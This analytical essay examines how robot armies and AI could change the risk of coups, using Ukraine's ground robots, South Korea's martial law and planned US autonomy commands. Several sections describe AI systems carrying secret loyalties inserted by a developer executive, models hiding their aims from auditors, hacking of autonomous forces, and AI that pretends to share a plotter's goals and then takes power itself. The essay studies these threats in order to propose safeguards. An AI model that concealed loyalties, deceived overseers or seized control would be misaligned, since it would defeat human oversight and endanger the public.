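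Humans operate most of these robots. Soldiers steered the vehicles at Lyptsi by remote control, and no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself, according to a CSIS report cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Severini, however, says that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed people. CSIS and Severini may define autonomy differently, and Severini also says that full autonomy has only just begun to affect strategy.

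A remotely controlled robot takes a soldier out of danger, but the soldier operating it can still refuse an order, so coup plotters would still have to recruit or deceive the operators. They might need fewer people, though. A Ukrainian commander quoted in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) said robots let fewer soldiers coordinate systems that used to need more. The commander also said people must stay involved in decisions.

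### The people behind the machines

Robots "don't need food, they don't need water," says a speaker quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, but someone has to charge or fuel them, load their ammunition, repair them and keep their radio links working. A support corps like CAPSAT in Madagascar might therefore matter more in an automated army than it does now.

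Ground robots also wear out or get blown up quickly. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of mines and small explosive drones. At that rate, August's missions across the whole front would have used up 6,000 to 8,000 robots. Such losses would matter less to plotters than to Ukraine, because a coup may last only one night, but they would become a serious problem if the coup turned into a civil war.

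Soldiers holding a captured ministry or broadcaster have to guard the doors, decide whom to let in, deal with angry crowds and get the staff to work. Remotely controlled robots could guard the doors, but plotters would still need someone inside who understood the place.

Running a country is harder still. Forethought expects sufficiently advanced AI to do most government and economic work. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1, but acknowledges that matching people at every physical task would take significant technical progress. Severini expects people to move from fighting into maintenance, improvement and training. He also thinks machines cannot replace people in politics, though they might remove much of the public's power to resist.

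In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) explains why automation came late to combat. Armies have long replaced people with tanks, artillery and aircraft, as factories replace workers with machines, but armies still needed people on the battlefield because fighting requires so many judgments. Progress in AI reduces this need. Gartzke also predicts that automation will make combatants less reluctant to attack civilians, because destroying an enemy's machines may not hurt the enemy enough to make it give in.

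Automation could also make officers less reluctant to wreck their own army in a coup. In the earlier example of an army with tanks, a destructive clash reduced a plotter's payoff by 2 whatever the outcome, and he acted only if his chance of success was above two thirds. If most of the losses were cheap robots and that reduction fell to zero, he would act if his chance was above one half. Plotters might therefore attempt more coups even if robots did not improve their chances of winning.

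### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is preparing to use such machines on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Under the planning memo, the command would have its own manpower, budget and career paths and would support the existing regional commands, according to Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its commander would therefore presumably not direct all autonomous forces in combat.

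The command does not exist yet. The president can create it without a new law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A memo published on 3 December set next October as the target for establishing the command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is uncertain.

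The army is also setting up its own autonomous systems command. It wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal 2028, and it is adding posts for drone and robotics specialists, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). So in the near term, automation will create new jobs for soldiers as well as replace some old ones. The memo setting out these plans also puts one office in charge of buying the army's priority autonomous systems. That office could still buy from several suppliers, and its choices would matter if Congress wanted to keep the army from depending on just one.

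### Whom the machines would obey

An army of robots would help plotters only if it followed their orders. It could do so, for example, if developers openly built its AI systems to obey one person or a small group above the law, which is called singular loyalty. In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority.

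Programming military robots to obey a head of state could look innocent, because a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Nobody has tested this reading in court. Forethought accepts that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and judges, legislators and generals would have good reasons to object to making them so. But Forethought worries that these officials would give way in a crisis, or that a popular president would overrule them.

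In South Korea, some soldiers sent on President Yoon's orders drove slowly, asked why they were flying or hesitated outside the chamber. Robots that treated his orders as valid would not have done these things, and might well have stopped the vote.

The ten-unit example shows roughly how much this could matter. The coup still needs six units, but the army has now automated four of the ten. The plotters need only two of the six human units if the automated units obey them, but all six if the automated units obey only lawful orders. The table shows the coup's chance of success, assuming that each human unit decides independently.

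| Chance that each human unit joins | All ten units are human | Four automated units obey the plotters | Four automated units obey only lawful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 11% | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 17% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 63% | 96% | 5% |

Automation can therefore make a coup either much easier or much harder. An army will seldom be certain which it has bought. Let q be the chance that its automated units would obey the plotters, and suppose that all four run the same software and so act together. If each human unit is 40 per cent likely to join, the coup's chance of success is about

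0.77q + 0.004(1 − q).

This is lower than the 17 per cent for an all-human army only if q is less than about 0.21. Automation would therefore make the country safer from a coup only if the chance that the machines would refuse were above roughly 80 per cent.

The example assumes that units outside the coup resist it. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes a more worrying case, in which a tenth of the AI systems are secretly loyal to the plotters, and that is enough because the rest do nothing during a constitutional crisis. In the ten-unit army, one automated unit could then win if the other nine stood by. AI that only refuses to join a coup may therefore protect a government much less than the table suggests. AI that resisted the coup would protect it better, but someone would have to trust the AI to decide which side was breaking the law.

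### Loyalties that nobody declares

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its declared users. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is a senior executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the executive could have them build the same loyalty into later models, some of which might eventually run military equipment.

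Using AI instead of soldiers would appeal to a plotter because hardly anyone else would have to know about the plot. If each confidant has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, as in the earlier example, cutting the number of confidants from 100 to two lowers the chance of exposure from 87 per cent to about 4 per cent. Soldiers who refused to join the coup would also have no warning that the machines beside them would take part.

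Experiments have shown that AI models can hide their aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that the deception was still basic and easy to discover. It also thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because people would have to do a lot of technical work. It is worried about a later period, when AI does that work and few people are left to see it.

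Auditors will improve as well, and nobody knows whether hiding a loyalty will remain harder than finding one. Forethought replies that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, and may not see the training data or the inside of the model. A plotter would also have trouble with testing, because he could not openly check whether an army's machines would follow him, and a failed private test might expose him.

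### Exclusive access and hacking

A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for itself. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain. Each copy could work every hour of the year, about five times as many hours as a full-time employee, which would give the company the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers.

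Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. It also expects companies to restrict access to their most dangerous systems while senior executives demand exceptions for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* similarly warns that a company using its most capable systems only internally could accumulate power without outsiders noticing.

Rivals may catch up before anyone can use a lead in AI, though Forethought argues that once AI speeds up AI research, a few months could be a very large advantage. Even billions of AI planners could not hold a ministry unless they also controlled people or machines there. Their advice might be more useful to a president trying to weaken the courts or win elections than to a colonel short of troops. Forethought also considers this slower route, which it thinks could end with a head of state dissolving the legislature.

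Hacking could be a more direct way to gain physical force. In Forethought's scenario, someone with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else takes control of some of an army's autonomous systems and disables others. The scenario depends on the army having automated much of its force, and the takeover would be easier if many systems shared the same weaknesses.

According to a 2026 version of the argument, some coups would need fewer people, even without a robot army, because AI hacking tools reduce the number of specialists a group needs to disrupt important networks at a critical moment. The concern became more pressing when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

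This argument seems right about disruption but less convincing about seizing power. In Turkey, cutting the mobile networks would have hurt the plotters too, and Myanmar's army probably didn't need its blackout to take power. A hacked command network might spread false orders, but commanders could still telephone one another if other lines worked.

Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos so they could repair their own systems. This helps defenders, but it also lets one company choose which of them get early access. A government that depended on such access would need the cooperation of one more supplier during a coup.

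### Would anyone have time to respond?

The last step in Forethought's argument is that opponents might notice too late. It suggests that AI could do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. Automated factories could then build weapons without workers who might report what they saw.

Factories still need land, electricity and materials, which are hard to hide. Ukraine, which is at war and has no need to conceal its purchases, contracted for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, according to News Anyway. A private company would probably attract attention long before it had a comparable force. Forethought argues, however, that ordinary industrial robots and the factories that make them could be converted quickly, so nothing might look like an army until late in the process. Any estimate of the conversion time is a guess, since no such robots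 or factories exist on the necessary scale.

There would be much less time to stop a coup if the machines were already in the army. In South Korea, legislators had time to vote partly because officers and soldiers stalled, and replacing the soldiers with machines would have removed many of those delays at once. This is a stronger reason for concern than the secret factory because it requires only reliable machines and a badly chosen rule about whom they obey, not a sudden leap in technology.

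### Can AI refuse?

A model might refuse to help with a coup, as some of the South Korean officers did. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, and compares Claude to a human soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

Abiri objects that these rules do not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military, where they would matter most. Anthropic told TIME only that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", so some of the same rules may apply. The public does not know what a military model would do if a president gave it an unlawful order. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the limits that mattered were in a contract rather than in the constitution.

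Abiri argues more broadly that a company can drop its principles when they become inconvenient, and that public institutions should decide such questions instead. He cites OpenAI, which described advertising as a last resort and later announced personalised ads. The criticism is reasonable, but public rules are also vulnerable in a self-coup, because the person attacking the institutions may be in charge of enforcing the rules. Rules would be harder to remove if changing them required both the company and the legislature to agree.

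Training a model to refuse also does not guarantee that it will. Forethought says developers struggle to train refusals that users cannot deliberately get round. It adds that a model may not recognise misuse from a single conversation, because part of a plot can look much like legal lobbying or software repair. It therefore recommends that companies keep records of use and review them for patterns.

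### Binding the machines to the law

Forethought recommends a rule that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. The rule works best when the law is clear. A military AI could probably recognise that eight soldiers on television have no authority to remove a president. President Yoon's declaration would be harder to judge, since even the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on it.

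An AI could have refused to clear South Korea's National Assembly without deciding whether martial law itself was valid, because the constitution does not let a president suspend the Assembly. Narrow rules like this seem more promising than asking an AI to judge which government is legitimate. They could still fail in unusual cases, so Forethought wants many independent groups to test military AI in a very wide range of scenarios before any army deploys it. It calls this perhaps the most important precaution.

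*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI agent, including autonomous weapons, to an identifiable legal person. Software would check each action against the law in force, and the authorities could revoke the agent's right to act. This would at least make it easier to establish who was responsible. But whoever ran the register could become very powerful in a coup, and a usurper would insist that his own decree was the law in force. The paper lists defence use among the limits of its design.

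Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Provided that the army could not switch the rule off, neither side in the ten-unit army could use the four automated units. If the plotters then needed a majority of the six human units, they would need four. At a 40 per cent chance each, the coup would have about an 18 per cent chance of success, almost the same as in an army with no automation.

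### Dividing control

Forethought also recommends that no single person control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could put small groups of these weapons under different officers, so that a general would have to go through his subordinates to use them all. Or it could require several people to approve any order to a large group. Both methods would restore some of the need for human cooperation that automation removes.

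Requiring several officers to approve an order would also slow the army down. If five officers have to approve, an enemy or a plotter can paralyse the force by capturing one of them. An army could require several approvals only for operations inside the country and leave ordinary defence to the normal chain of command, but it would then need a reliable way to distinguish the two.

Using several suppliers reduces a different risk, that one secret loyalty could affect every machine. Suppose the four automated units come from one supplier and have a 20 per cent chance of all obeying the plotters. If each human unit is 40 per cent likely to join, the coup has about a 16 per cent chance of success. If two suppliers provide two units each, and each pair independently has the same 20 per cent chance of obeying, the coup's chance of success falls to about 9 per cent. The benefit disappears if both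 suppliers built their systems with the same compromised AI, which is why Forethought wants the army to use AI from different developers as well.

An off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgment could stop machines that had joined a coup. But plotters could also use it to disable the government's defences, so it would be a new chokepoint for them to seize, as radio stations have been in past coups. It would make sense to divide control of the switch among several people, but they would need to be able to act within hours.

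### Audits and shared access

Auditors could look for secret loyalties before a government used a model. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the records of how the company built it. If five audits each had an independent one in five chance of finding a secret loyalty, at least one of them would find it about 67 per cent of the time. The chance would be lower if the audits all used the same methods and missed the same things.

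Companies could also make tampering harder by having several people review code changes and by regularly checking that nobody has altered a finished model. These controls would have to apply to the most senior executives, who have the most power to waive them. Forethought worries that companies will drop measures that slow down research, so it recommends developing ones that slow it less before anyone has a strong reason to resist them.

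Sharing access to AI would reduce the advantage of any one group. Forethought proposes making most planning and strategy tools widely available, but giving dangerous hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems. It prefers to have several government bodies oversee weapons-design tools rather than share them widely, because sharing could help terrorists or hostile states. It also argues against merging the leading developers into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

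*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that companies set rules for who may use their most capable internal systems, create a board and a team to oversee that use, and tell selected officials what the systems can do. Informing only the executive branch would do little good if the threat came from the president. Forethought proposes also informing legislators from all the major parties.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections before seizing power. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, can't be changed without another party's consent. The Pentagon's attempt to drop Anthropic over its terms suggests that this protection is weaker than it sounds, since a government can look for a more accommodating supplier. Another reply is that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable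 safeguards could prevent some attempts. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count the coups that people never seriously considered.

### The AI might keep the power

Even a successful AI-enabled coup might not leave its leader in charge. If his AI systems are only pretending to share his aims, they could help him take power and then take it from him. Forethought accepts this possibility but argues that people could still attempt such coups, because they might not know the AI was deceiving them, and that some of these coups would succeed for a while.

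A plotter who took this risk seriously would be more cautious. In the earlier calculation, he gained G if his coup succeeded and lost P if it failed. Suppose there is also a chance b that the AI turns on him after a successful coup, and that he then loses P as well. He acts only if

p > P / ((1 − b)(G + P)),

where p is the coup's chance of success. With G and P both 6, the threshold is one half if b is zero and two thirds if b is 0.25. If b is 0.5, he would need to be certain of success just to break even. But this deters only plotters who believe in the danger, and someone who already trusts an AI with a coup may be unusually confident that it is loyal.

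AI that obeyed every order would be dangerous if a usurper controlled it, but AI that decided for itself when to resist its commanders could also be dangerous if its judgment or aims were bad. Refusing to act carries less of this second risk than fighting for whichever side the AI considers lawful. This is a reason to build AI that refuses unlawful orders but leaves active resistance to people, and to keep enough soldiers outside the automated units to resist.
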